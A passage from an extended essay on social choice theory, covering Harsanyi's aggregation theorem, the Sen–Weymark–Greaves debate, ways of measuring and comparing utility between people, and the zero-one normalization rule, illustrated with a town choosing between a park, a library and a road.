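Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that if both levels and units of utility are comparable between people, and there are at least three people, only two kinds of rule meet four demands. The rule must treat everyone alike, and it must prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. People whose utility is the same under two options must not affect how those options rank. And when two people's interests conflict, the rule must not always favor the better off. Such a rule is either leximin, or it ranks options by the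 sum of utilities, except perhaps when the sums are equal. So with both comparisons, Arrow's impossibility no longer applies, and the remaining dispute is about how much priority to give the worst off.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi seemed to reach the sum by another road, with no comparison between people among the premises. Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is about preferences over lotteries, the raw material of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state it with these assumptions:

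- Every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The preferences are complete, transitive and free of jumps, and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference between them. (Decision theorists call this last requirement independence, but it is unrelated to Arrow's condition.)
- Society's preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
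- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Let uᵢ be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for person i and v one for society. Then there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every option x,

v(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

If society also prefers P to Q whenever somebody prefers P and nobody prefers Q, we can choose weights that are all positive. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991, calls such rules "weighted utilitarian" and classes the theorem as a single-profile result, meaning that it takes one population with fixed preferences. Arrow's independence condition links the results for different profiles, so it has no effect here, and the impossibility does not arise.

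Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proves the theorem with linear algebra. Replacing one lottery with another changes the probability of each option x by some amount d(x), and these amounts sum to zero. Person i's expected utility then changes by the sum of d(x)uᵢ(x) over all options, and society's by the sum of d(x)v(x). If no individual's expected utility changes, everyone is indifferent between the lotteries, and by assumption society is too. The change in social utility is therefore a linear function of d that is zero whenever all the individual changes are zero. Any such function is a weighted sum of the individual changes.

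It is easy to see why when there is only one person. Suppose a change d raises the person's expected utility by 1 and society's by a, and another change e raises the person's by t. Then the person is indifferent to the difference between e and t times d, so society is too, and e must raise society's utility by t times a. The proof then brings in other people one at a time, and each adds a term to the sum. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), society's utility stays close to a weighted sum even with small violations of the Pareto requirement.

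The theorem guarantees that weights exist but does not determine their values. If we double group 3's numbers and halve its weight, we describe the same social preference, so we can't learn who cares more from the weights alone. Harsanyi also assumes the social preference at the start, and any set of positive weights defines one that satisfies all of the assumptions.

In the town, the theorem allows society to have any preferences over lotteries between the park, the library and the road that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If the three groups have weights of 36, 26 and 47, each option has a weighted total of 54.8, and so does every lottery over them. If one lottery were better than another for some group and no worse for the rest, its total would be higher, so this never happens. There are also no two different lotteries between which all three groups are indifferent. The Pareto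 requirements therefore never apply, and the theorem only allows us to rewrite society's preferences as a weighted sum.

Large elections are in much the same position. The weights are unique only if no one's utility function is a linear combination of other people's, plus a constant. With k options, at most k − 1 people can meet that requirement, so with five candidates the weights on a million voters can't be unique. Among a million voters, somebody nearly always prefers the less-liked candidate, so unanimity gives little guidance.

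Economists who use Harsanyi's theorem to justify averaging people's utilities have the same problem. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) describes two populations of equal size choosing between a and b, where everyone's utility for b is set to 0. In the first population, 90% of people value a at 1 and 10% value it at −1. In the second, 30% value it at 1 and 70% at −1. The two populations' averages add up to 0.4, so a wins. If people in the second population care three times as much, so that their values are 3 and −3, the total is −0.4 and b wins. Each person makes the same choices in both versions, so we can't use choice data to determine which is right.

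Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose combining choices instead of utilities. In their example, society would choose a with a probability of 60%, the average of the shares choosing a in the two populations, however intense anyone's preferences are. They prove that this rule follows from a Pareto principle for probabilities, which requires, for instance, that if every group is at least twice as likely to choose x as y, society must be too. The proposal avoids comparing intensities, but it produces a lottery instead of the collective ranking that cardinal utilities were meant to provide, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each group gets.

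Further axioms can also fix the weights. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives unique weights from people's preferences over lotteries alone. But an impartial rule with only that information must treat any two people who accept the same gambles alike, even if one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Such weights are a convention for adding utilities, which may be good enough, but they are not evidence of how much people care.

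Harsanyi had another theorem that does give equal weights. In it, an impartial observer chooses between social arrangements while having an equal chance of turning out to be each member of society, and these equal chances produce the equal weights. However, the observer must first judge how being a member of group 1 with the park compares with being a member of group 3 with the road, so the theorem assumes a comparison between people.

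### Does the theorem show that welfare should be added?

Sen had a further objection, which would hold even if we knew the right weights. Harsanyi took the theorem to justify utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare. Sen replied that the theorem involves "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum could be social welfare. The individual numbers only predict choices between lotteries, and welfare might be measured on a different scale.

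Suppose someone is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. The square root of the amount can then serve as their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, since √25 = 5 is the average of √0 = 0 and √100 = 10. On that scale, going from 0 to 25 adds as much utility as going from 25 to 100. This may be because extra money does less good to someone who already has some. Or each unit of money may do the person equal good, and the person may simply dislike risk. In that case, going from 25 to 100 does three times as much good as going from 0 to 25, and a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is not a sum of welfare.

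Weymark sharpened the objection by pointing out that the sum itself depends on which numbers we use to represent preferences. The axioms concern an ordering of lotteries, and any increasing function of expected utility represents the same ordering. If we replace each person's expected utility Uᵢ with its exponential, everyone's preferences stay the same. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the same social preference now appears as a product. On this view, the theorem represents social preferences in a convenient form and does not show that welfare is something to add. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark later granted that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think it gave Harsanyi the normative support he needed.

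Sen wrote in 1976 that the welfare numbers come from introspection and need not show up in anyone's choices. Harsanyi was not persuaded. He argued in 1977 that a society that ranks policies by a linear combination of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is utilitarian, and that refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "camouflage operation".

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether the debate was substantive. Greaves compares "well-being" to "twice as big" as applied to cubic packages. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a cube twice as big has twice the side length, surface area or volume. Greaves suggests that talk of well-being before the 1940s was similarly unsettled. It ranked lives by how good they were for the person living them, but didn't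 settle how to measure the differences between them. If so, Harsanyi was free to use lotteries to define the word precisely, and could prove utilitarianism true in that sense.

This is a good reply to the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities, provided that nothing else had already fixed the gaps. The reply may be even stronger for the popular will, where the question is how much people want things. Someone who would accept a large risk of getting the road for a small chance of the park wants the park very much, in at least one ordinary sense. But Greaves's argument is about each person's scale separately. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi has established only weighted utilitarianism and sets aside the comparison between people.

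Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with a theorem that starts from the independent concept of utility he asked for. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has comparable welfare numbers for everyone and ranks riskless outcomes by their sum. If this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, the welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Any other social observer who meets those conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same numbers.

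An example of Hosoya's shows why. Suppose person 1's welfare equals an amount of money x, while their choices between lotteries give a utility of √x. By Harsanyi's theorem, the social ranking must add some multiple of √x to person 2's utility. Moving person 1 from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4 or from 4 to 9 raises √x by 1 each time, so each move must make up for the same loss to person 2. But a utilitarian adds up welfare, and the moves raise x by 1, 3 and 5, so they can't all make up for the same loss. The contradiction disappears only if welfare and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility are related by a straight line.

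The theorem requires a continuous range of outcomes and requires that each person's welfare can vary independently of everyone else's, so it doesn't cover a town choosing among three options. Its main assumption, the Pareto requirement, is also open to dispute. A utilitarian who believes that the person in the example merely dislikes risk would want to maximize expected welfare, and so would rank an even chance of 0 or 100 above a certain 25, although the person is indifferent between them. That ranking violates the Pareto requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to this utilitarian. Hosoya also traces the problem to the Pareto requirement. If a lottery affects only one person's money, the requirement obliges society to take exactly the risks that person would take, but someone acting for others might reasonably be more careful.

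I think Hosoya's worry is serious for a trustee looking after people's welfare but much less so for someone trying to state what people want, because a popular will that overrode everyone's attitude to risk would hardly be theirs. Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument therefore suits the popular will better than it suits utilitarian ethics. But their utilitarian starts with welfare numbers that can be compared between people, so their argument also assumes the comparison.

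Other critics reject Harsanyi's conditions themselves. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces the debate about fair distribution to a 1967 article by the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose two residents want the same allotment equally, and society is indifferent about which of them gets it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms then require society to be indifferent between giving it to one of them outright and tossing a coin for it, although most people would consider the coin fairer.

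Disagreement among citizens about facts is a more serious difficulty for democratic politics. As *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out, Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and it fails when people use their own. Suppose a proposed road will either reduce traffic or increase it. One resident gains 1 if traffic falls, loses 2 if it rises, and is 90% sure that it will fall. Another, a shopkeeper, gains 1 if traffic rises, loses 2 if it falls, and is 90% sure that it will rise. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so both vote for the road. But whichever way the traffic goes, one will gain 1 and the other will lose 2, for a total of −1. Even with comparable units and equal weights, adding their utilities therefore counts against a road that both of them want.

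## Can strength of preference be observed and compared between people?

All of this takes people's utilities as given, and the standard objection is that nobody can obtain them. The classic statement of it is in the economist Lionel Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Robbins was responding to the argument that moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total utility, because people value an extra pound less the more they have. He replied that this premise is about one person's valuations, so it doesn't support a comparison between two people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't settle it, because A and B may each claim to get more. Robbins added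 that testing their bloodstreams wouldn't settle it either, because that would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

Arrow built a similar view into social choice theory. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he treated a ranking as a full description of a person's tastes, assuming that nobody can measure utility in a way that matters for judging welfare.

The objection makes two claims. The first is that a person's choices reveal the order of their preferences but not their strength. The second is that nothing two people do shows how one's unit of utility compares with the other's. The economist William Stanley Jevons had already made the second claim in 1871. He wrote that one mind's susceptibility might be "a thousand times greater than that of another", and that if it were greater by the same ratio in every direction, nobody could ever find out. A person who felt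 every joy and disappointment a thousand times more strongly would still make ordinary choices, because people weigh their feelings only against other feelings of their own.

The claim about single people is slightly too strong, even for plain rankings. Someone who ranks the park above the library and the library above the road must prefer the park to the road more strongly than the park to the library, whatever numbers represent the ranking. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, concludes that choices reveal some differences in strength. But we need more evidence than a ranking to tell whether the gap between park and library is larger than the gap between library and road.

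### Choices between lotteries

The von Neumann–Morgenstern method gave the library a utility of 0.8 for group 1, but Arrow doubted in 1951 that such numbers measure anything relevant to welfare. He pointed out that we could square every utility and describe the same person as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers. He also thought that using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to distribute income would make people's shares depend on their taste for gambling.

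Pearce has an answer to the point about squares. Suppose that a coin toss settles a person's income, and the person would just barely accept a certain loss on tails in return for a rise from 20 to 30 on heads. Suppose the same loss on tails is also just worth accepting for a rise from 30 to 46, and for a rise from 46 to 71. If the person maximizes expected utility and the loss on tails costs L units, then

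½[U(30) − U(20)] = ½[U(46) − U(30)] = ½[U(71) − U(46)] = ½L.

The three rises are therefore equal on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale but unequal on the squared scale, although the person would make the same sacrifice for each. The loss can measure the rises because heads and tails never happen together, so what the person gets on one shouldn't affect the value of money on the other. Pearce takes equal intervals on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale as a good guess at what matters equally to the person.

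The guess can be wrong, because people sometimes care about what might have happened. Pearce borrows an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which someone who normally eats cereal for breakfast wants champagne after learning that a nuclear war has just been averted.

People also depart from expected utility in a more systematic way. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais put some choices to Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, and Savage's answers violated his own axioms. In a well-known version, people first choose between 1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first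 choice implies that 0.11 × U(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U(5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Savage decided on reflection that his answers had been mistaken, but most people never reexamine their choices in this way.

This affects any attempt to measure the town's preferences, because the result will depend on how we ask. A member of group 1 who is indifferent between a certain library and an 80% chance of the park should also be indifferent between a 50% chance of the library and a 40% chance of the park, with the road as the alternative in both cases. Someone who puts a special value on certainty, as Allais's subjects seem to, might need only a 35% chance of the park to match the 50% chance of the library. The library's utility is then 0.8 by the first comparison and 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 by the second.

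That is a measurement error, and we can estimate its size by asking in several ways. If the units were comparable, the error would not change the town's choice, since the library's total would fall only from 1.8 to 1.7, still above the park's 1.4. But refining the method gives no information about the units themselves, because Jevons's hypersensitive person accepts the same gambles as anyone else with the same relative preferences.

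### Ratings of feelings

Surveys produce numbers more directly, by asking people how happy they are, or how satisfied with their lives, on a scale such as 0 to 10. Unlike lottery choices, these answers concern feelings rather than wants. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), the economist Arthur Pigou warned that the strength of a desire is not always proportional to the satisfaction from fulfilling it, partly because people want things that then disappoint them. Desire is what matters for the popular will, but if people could report feelings on a common scale, they could perhaps report desires on one too.

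Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out two conditions that must hold before we can add up people's ratings. Each person's reporting must be linear, so that every step on the scale stands for the same change in feeling. The points on the scale must also mean the same thing for different people.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged both assumptions in 2019. For example, if everyone in one group answers 6, while half of another group answers 3 and half answers 8, the averages are 6 and 5.5, and the first group looks happier. But if true happiness is the square of the answer, the averages are 36 and 36.5, and the second group is happier. Squaring keeps the answers in the same order, so someone who believes that the answers only give an order has no reason to prefer either conclusion. Bond and Lang went through nine prominent areas of happiness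 research and reversed the standard result in each with transformations they considered plausible. They also tested and rejected the assumption that different groups use the scale in the same way.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether low ratings of feelings precede what they call "get-me-out-of-here actions", such as leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, as well as hospital visits. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that follow randomly chosen people over time. The data cover 34 years in Germany, 25 in the United Kingdom and 20 in Australia, according to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*.

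In all three countries studied, the lower people's ratings were, the more likely they were to act, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports, for instance, that people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. A single rating of feelings also predicted behaviour better than a collection of socioeconomic variables did. It is not yet known whether the pattern holds in poorer countries.

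The straight line is some evidence that reporting is roughly linear. If the step from 7 to 8 stood for five times the change in feeling that the step from 1 to 2 does, as squaring implies, we might expect the line to bend. The line would still be straight if the tendency to leave followed a curve in feeling that exactly cancelled the curve in reporting, but that would be a coincidence. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests that asking whether ratings are ordinal or cardinal is too narrow, and that the useful question is how close to cardinal they are. That seems the right response to Bond and Lang's reversals, because a reversal that needs an extreme transformation is less worrying than one that needs only a slight transformation.

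Bending everybody's scale in the same way, with its ends fixed, would not change the order of the options in the town. Under each option one group is at 0, one is at 1, and one is in between. The bend keeps the middle numbers in the same order, so the totals stay in the same order too. The library could lose its lead only if the scale meant different things for different groups.

Kaiser and Oswald's results also bear on comparisons between people, but less decisively. Their pattern holds across many people, which would be surprising if each used the scale in their own way. Someone who answers 3 tends to be closer to leaving a job than someone else who answers 6. However, people decide whether to quit by weighing their own feelings against each other. Jevons's hypersensitive person dislikes the job a thousand times as much as others do, but also dreads the search for a new one a thousand times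 as much, and so quits no sooner.

Pearce agrees with Arrow that there is no deep sense in which going from 0° to 1° is the same increase as going from 100° to 101°. But Pearce argues that temperatures still differ from satisfaction ratings. We can show anyone what 30° Fahrenheit means, since water freezes at that temperature and vodka doesn't, but when someone rates their satisfaction at 80, we can't point to anything outside them to show what the number means.

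### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference in pleasure that a given person can notice, as a natural unit. He treated every such difference as equal, whoever feels it. We would then count how many of these steps separate one option from another for each person, and add up the steps.

Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1975 that one just-noticeable step in preference should count equally for everyone. He held that if one of two people prefers x to y and the other can't tell them apart, x is better for the pair. If a change raises Ann by one noticeable step and lowers Ben by slightly less than one, Ben doesn't notice his loss, so the change is an improvement. Repeating it fifty times raises Ann by fifty steps and lowers Ben by just under fifty, and each repetition is an improvement. The same holds with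 Ann and Ben swapped, so the only consistent rate of exchange is one step for one step. Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa later reached a related result, in which each person's weight in the social total is inversely proportional to the size of their just-noticeable difference.

This is the only proposal that derives a unit for comparing people from their behaviour alone, but the unit may measure how finely they can tell options apart rather than how strongly they prefer them. In Pearce's example, John can distinguish two amounts of ice cream if they differ by a fortieth of an ounce, and Jake can if they differ by an eightieth. An extra ounce is then worth 40 units to John and 80 to Jake. But Jake may have a fine palate and hardly care about ice cream, or not like it at all.

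A defender could fairly reply that the relevant steps are in satisfaction, not ounces, but choices don't show the difference between the two. If Jake likes ice cream even slightly, he picks the larger portion whenever he notices which is larger, just as John does.

The town example has an additional problem, because no series of tiny steps leads from a road to a park. We could create one by varying the probability of getting each. Suppose the smallest change in probability that members of groups 1 and 2 notice is two percentage points, while members of group 3 notice a change of one. Group 3 then has 100 steps between its worst option and its best, and the others have 50. This would double group 3's weight and put the road first, but only because its members notice smaller changes in probability.

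### Imagining being each person in turn

In a different approach, a single judge makes the comparison that Harsanyi's impartial observer needs by imagining having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Economists call this extended sympathy.

Asking people to choose between lotteries over whose position they will be in gives complete comparisons of utility. Suppose Sara has an even chance of turning out to be in group 1 or group 3, and is indifferent between the library and the road. The library is better than the road by 0.8 of group 1's units for group 1, and worse by 1 of group 3's units for group 3. Sara's indifference implies that one of group 3's units is worth 0.8 of one of group 1's. Enough questions of this kind would fix the relative size of everybody's units and also allow comparisons of utility levels.

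But these results depend on Sara's judgement, and another judge, Vicky, may answer differently. Harsanyi thought that people's judgements would converge as they learned more about each other. He also argued that if two people behave alike in every observable way, supposing a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". Pearce accepts neither argument. Pearce thinks that two people who behave alike may well have the same experiences, but that it is reasonable to give some probability to a difference.

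Pearce also doubts that full information would be enough to compare preferences between individuals. In one example, a future technology lets us know exactly what it is like to be Jane, a musician, and her dog Spot. Jane never gets as excited as Spot does before dinner, and Spot never feels what Jane feels when she listens to Bach. Two people who knew all this might still disagree about whether they would rather be Jane or Spot, in which case perfect knowledge of both minds would not settle the comparison.

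Arrow later considered extended sympathy as a possible basis for a theory of justice, but he remained uneasy about it. In 1977 he wrote that comparisons between people seemed to deny "an element of mutual incommensurability among people", though he admitted that he could not express the point well or defend it with confidence.

### Rough comparisons

Crude comparisons may be possible even if precise ones are not. Sen thought people could judge without precise measurement whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the other Romans' losses. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, compares Zara, who is healthy and safe along with her family and friends, with Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his family and friends. Zara is better off than Juan on any account of welfare.

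Ordinary evidence supports such judgements in smaller matters too. Pearce imagines five young children choosing between x and y. Four prefer x, but they shrug and ask to go back to playing. The fifth says that x would be a catastrophe. The five rankings don't include these reactions, but most people responsible for the children would hesitate to choose x because of them.

Pivato also argues that everyone already compares different minds. People remember being happier or unhappier in the past, save money because they expect it to do more good to their older selves, and decide whether to have therapy or take up the piano. Education and age change people's beliefs and desires, so these are all comparisons between psychologically different individuals. If people can make these comparisons, it would be odd if they could never compare themselves with a similar neighbour. Pivato then shows how one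 might join many such local comparisons into a chain that reaches quite different people, provided that the comparisons don't contradict each other.

A sceptic can answer that memory connects us to our past selves and nothing similar connects us to other people. This is somewhat persuasive, but it applies less to our future selves, because we have no memories of them.

*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2009) represents such comparisons with an incomplete ordering. It ranks pairs, each made up of a mind and a set of circumstances, so it might compare Zara's mind in Zara's situation with Juan's mind in Juan's. For any one mind, the ordering must agree with that mind's own preferences. For any pair and any other mind, there must also be circumstances in which the other mind would be clearly better off than the first, and circumstances in which it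 would be clearly worse off. Other comparisons may remain open, either because we don't know the answer or because there isn't one.

If we can compare people's utilities only partially, we may still be able to rank some options collectively. Sen proposed this in 1970 for sums of utility. We allow a range of weights for people's units rather than a single set, and we declare x better than y only if x has the higher total under every set of weights in the range.

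In the town example, suppose we know only that no group's unit is more than r times as large as another's. The library beats the park if group 2's gain of 1 outweighs the combined losses of 0.2 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 3. In the least favourable case, groups 1 and 3 have weight r and group 2 has weight 1, so the library is certain to beat the park if 1 > 0.6r, that is, if r < 1.67. By the same reasoning, the library is certain to beat the road if r < 1.5, and the park is certain to beat the road if r < 1.11.

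| Largest possible ratio between two groups' units | What the town can conclude |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | library, then park, then road |
| 1.4 | library first, park and road undecided |
| 1.6 | library above park, everything else undecided |
| 2 | nothing |

The Pareto condition alone ranks none of these options, since each group has a different favourite. With a ratio of up to 1.4, the town has a best option without anyone having to say exactly how much group 3 cares.

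Pivato points out that many public decisions need no more than this, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or quarantine a few people to protect millions. The stakes in those cases are very unequal. They usually aren't in contested elections or votes on parks, and the table shows how quickly conclusions become impossible as the possible error grows. A town whose units could be wrong by a factor of two would learn nothing from adding them up.

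### What evidence can't supply

Even obvious comparisons between people depend on limiting how far their sensitivities differ. If Nero were sensitive enough, his pleasure at the burning of Rome would outweigh the Romans' suffering. No observation of Nero rules this out, so the limit must be justified some other way.

Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, suggests that the missing element is an ordinary principle of reasoning. If ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string, and we learn only that seven cut more red than blue and three cut more blue than red, it is reasonable to believe that the red pieces are longer in total. Some student may have cut an enormous length of blue, but we have no more reason to suspect this of one student than of another. Coakley applies the same principle to welfare, and requires only that our beliefs be justified,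 not certain.

In the town, Coakley's method could not rank the options from the groups' rankings alone, because the three rankings are symmetrical. If we also have the lottery results, and are equally uncertain about the size of each group's unit, then each unit has the same expected size. The expected totals are therefore in proportion to 1.8, 1.4 and 1.3, and the library comes first. Jevons's thousandfold difference is still possible under this approach, but it is as likely to favour one group as another.

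Robbins had imagined a person who rejects that symmetry, someone from another civilization who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins wrote that we might be outraged but couldn't prove this person wrong. Coakley replies that this person needs evidence for treating people differently and has none. That is a good reply, but it relies on a principle about where the burden of proof lies, and the behaviour of the two castes doesn't establish that principle.

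List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, argues that evidence alone cannot settle how one person's utility compares with another's. Suppose we had far better evidence than anybody has, and facial expressions, heartbeats or brain activity tracked each person's utility perfectly. It would still be consistent to hold that the same reading goes with a thousand times more pleasure in one person than in another. Comparisons follow only if we add a premise, such as that the same reading means the same utility in everybody. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's premise is instead that everyone's utility runs on the same scale from 0 to 1, as in the zero-one rule. Comparing people by their willingness to pay requires the premise that a given sum is the same sacrifice for everybody, which is implausible because it is a smaller sacrifice for the rich.

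List compares this to translation, following the philosopher W. V. Quine. If speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speakers' behaviour fits both. Translators choose "rabbit". Their choice goes beyond the evidence but isn't arbitrary, and nobody concludes that translation is impossible.

Arrow's claim that comparisons have no meaning therefore requires both the fact that behaviour can't settle them and the view that a statement is meaningless if no observation could decide it. Robbins's position was milder. He objected to presenting equal capacity for satisfaction as a scientific finding, but thought that societies could reasonably assume it for taxation. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his differences with a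 critic as "very slender".

Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, grants that reliable comparisons of utility between people can't be obtained, but uses stipulated ones to test voting rules. In a simulation, the researcher stipulates everybody's utilities on a common scale and counts how often each rule elects the candidate with the highest total. The same stipulation applies to every rule, so it need not favour any of them. But a town can't find out its own will by stipulating its residents' utilities.

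The objection is wrong about strength of preference within a person, which lottery choices measure with an error that we can partly check. But it is right that choices, ratings and noticeable differences don't reveal the relative size of two people's units unless we assume something about how people resemble each other. That assumption can be modest. The library is what the town wants most, by total utility, if every group's unit is less than one and a half times the size of any other's.

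## Can a rule for comparing people be adopted instead of measured?

If we can't measure how large one person's unit of utility is relative to another's, a group could adopt a rule that sets the sizes. The best-known candidate is the zero-one rule, which gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1 before adding up the utilities. Economists call the result relative utilitarianism. The town's numbers already run from 0 to 1 for every group, so the library wins again, with a total of 1.8.

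Under this rule, nobody has to find out how sensitive anyone is. The rule fixes the two ends of each person's scale, and the person's choices between lotteries show where the other options lie between them. Jevons's hypersensitive person gets the same scale as everybody else. The rule has three main defences, which start from very different premises.

### Taking preference satisfaction literally

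Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare people. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers it to be, whatever they feel about it. A utility number then only shows how high an outcome stands in someone's ranking. Suppose that Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their own rankings. Neither has any preference satisfied, so Jill cannot have less welfare than Ira. Anyone who still thinks Jill is worse off must mean something else, perhaps that she suffers more. The same reasoning applies at the top. Once the tops and bottoms of their rankings are matched, cardinal utilities determine every comparison in between.

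Hausman also argued from a change in preferences. Suppose Jill's preferences become the same as Ira's, and she is at the bottom of her new ranking, as she was of her old one. Her preferences are as well satisfied as before, so her welfare has not changed. But she now matches Ira exactly, so the two must be equally well off, and must have been before the change too.

The argument requires a scale with ends. If people can always imagine something better, they have no best option to set at 1. The scale also has to cover everything a person has conceived of, not just the options on a ballot. So if two people have the same tastes and the same life, the one who can imagine greater bliss counts as worse off. Hausman found results like this unacceptable and used them against the view that well-being is preference satisfaction. In a reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*,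 Weintraub sets out Hausman's reasoning in three steps: preference satisfaction can be compared only by the zero-one rule, the zero-one rule is unfair, and a conception of well-being that allows no acceptable comparisons is untenable. Weintraub rejects Hausman's arguments for the first step and argues that the third would also count against other plausible conceptions of the good.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes a family of such rules, each of which picks a statistical feature of a person's utilities and treats it as equal for everybody. The zero-one rule equalizes the range. Sen suggested in 1970 that it would be just as symmetrical to set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. In the town, that puts the library first with 1.21, but the road, at 0.95, overtakes the park, at 0.84. Another method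 equalizes the variance, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean.

Sen's version gives a resident of group 1 with the park 0.56 and a resident of group 2 with the library 0.77, although both have their favourite. Hausman can answer that if utility only marks how far the world matches someone's preferences, those two numbers ought to be equal. So the existence of other scales doesn't refute him. But his argument applies only to people who accept that literal view of utility, and he wanted them to give it up.

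A popular will concerns what people want, so the literal view fits it better than it fits welfare. The view still has the drawback that the zero-one rule scores everyone's best option 1 and worst option 0, however much they care about the difference. It therefore treats someone who mildly prefers one of two films the same as someone who dreads one of two operations, unless the scale also includes other things that each of them cares about.

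### Equal say

Macías argues for the zero-one rule on political grounds. *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* treats the comparison between people as a constitutional choice, which modern democracies have already made by adopting "one man, one vote". On this reading, the principle requires us to assume that all people are equally sensitive and equally valuable. We therefore put their utilities on equal scales before looking for the highest total.

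The analogy works to a point, because under the zero-one rule nobody can add more than 1 to the gap between two options, just as nobody can cast more than one vote. The rule also stops people from gaining by inflating all their reports. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, points out that if a rule adds up raw reports, someone who reports the highest utility for every item gets all the items.

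But several rules can be defended as giving people an equal say. Aziz lists fairness among seven justifications for putting utilities on equal scales, and describes a voter who spreads a utility of 1 over the options as having "one" vote, which is Sen's alternative, not the zero-one rule. The abstract of *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes the same claim for equal variance. A town might want a common scale to give people an equal say, but that aim doesn't determine which scale to use.

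### Relaxing Arrow's conditions

The third defence consists of theorems. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries and proved that only the zero-one sum meets the weaker set. Mainly, they removed from the independence condition the demand that the collective ranking ignore intensity. They argue that evidence that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x can come only from how the two compare x and y with other options. A condition that forbids looking at other options therefore rules out this evidence.

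Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, object that Dhillon and Mertens offer no result when some people have identical or exactly opposed preferences. That would exclude any town whose residents fall into like-minded groups. Peitler and Schlag separate two restrictions in Arrow's framework. The first is that the group's ranking of the options it can choose from, called the menu, must not depend on preferences about anything off the menu. The second, which Arrow left implicit, is menu independence, which means that removing an option from the menu must not change the ranking of the rest. They also require the group's preferences to obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, to respect unanimity and to treat people alike. No rule can satisfy all of these requirements, so one restriction must be relaxed.

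Peitler and Schlag relax each slightly, in turn. They call an option comparable to a set of others if every person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, which puts it within everyone's existing scale.

- If only the removal of comparable options has to leave the ranking alone, while preferences about things off the menu still don't count, the rule must be the zero-one sum with each person's 0 and 1 set by the menu.
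- If menu independence holds in full, but preferences about comparable options off the menu are the only ones the ranking must ignore, the rule must be the zero-one sum with 0 and 1 set by all the options that are possible in the setting, available or not.

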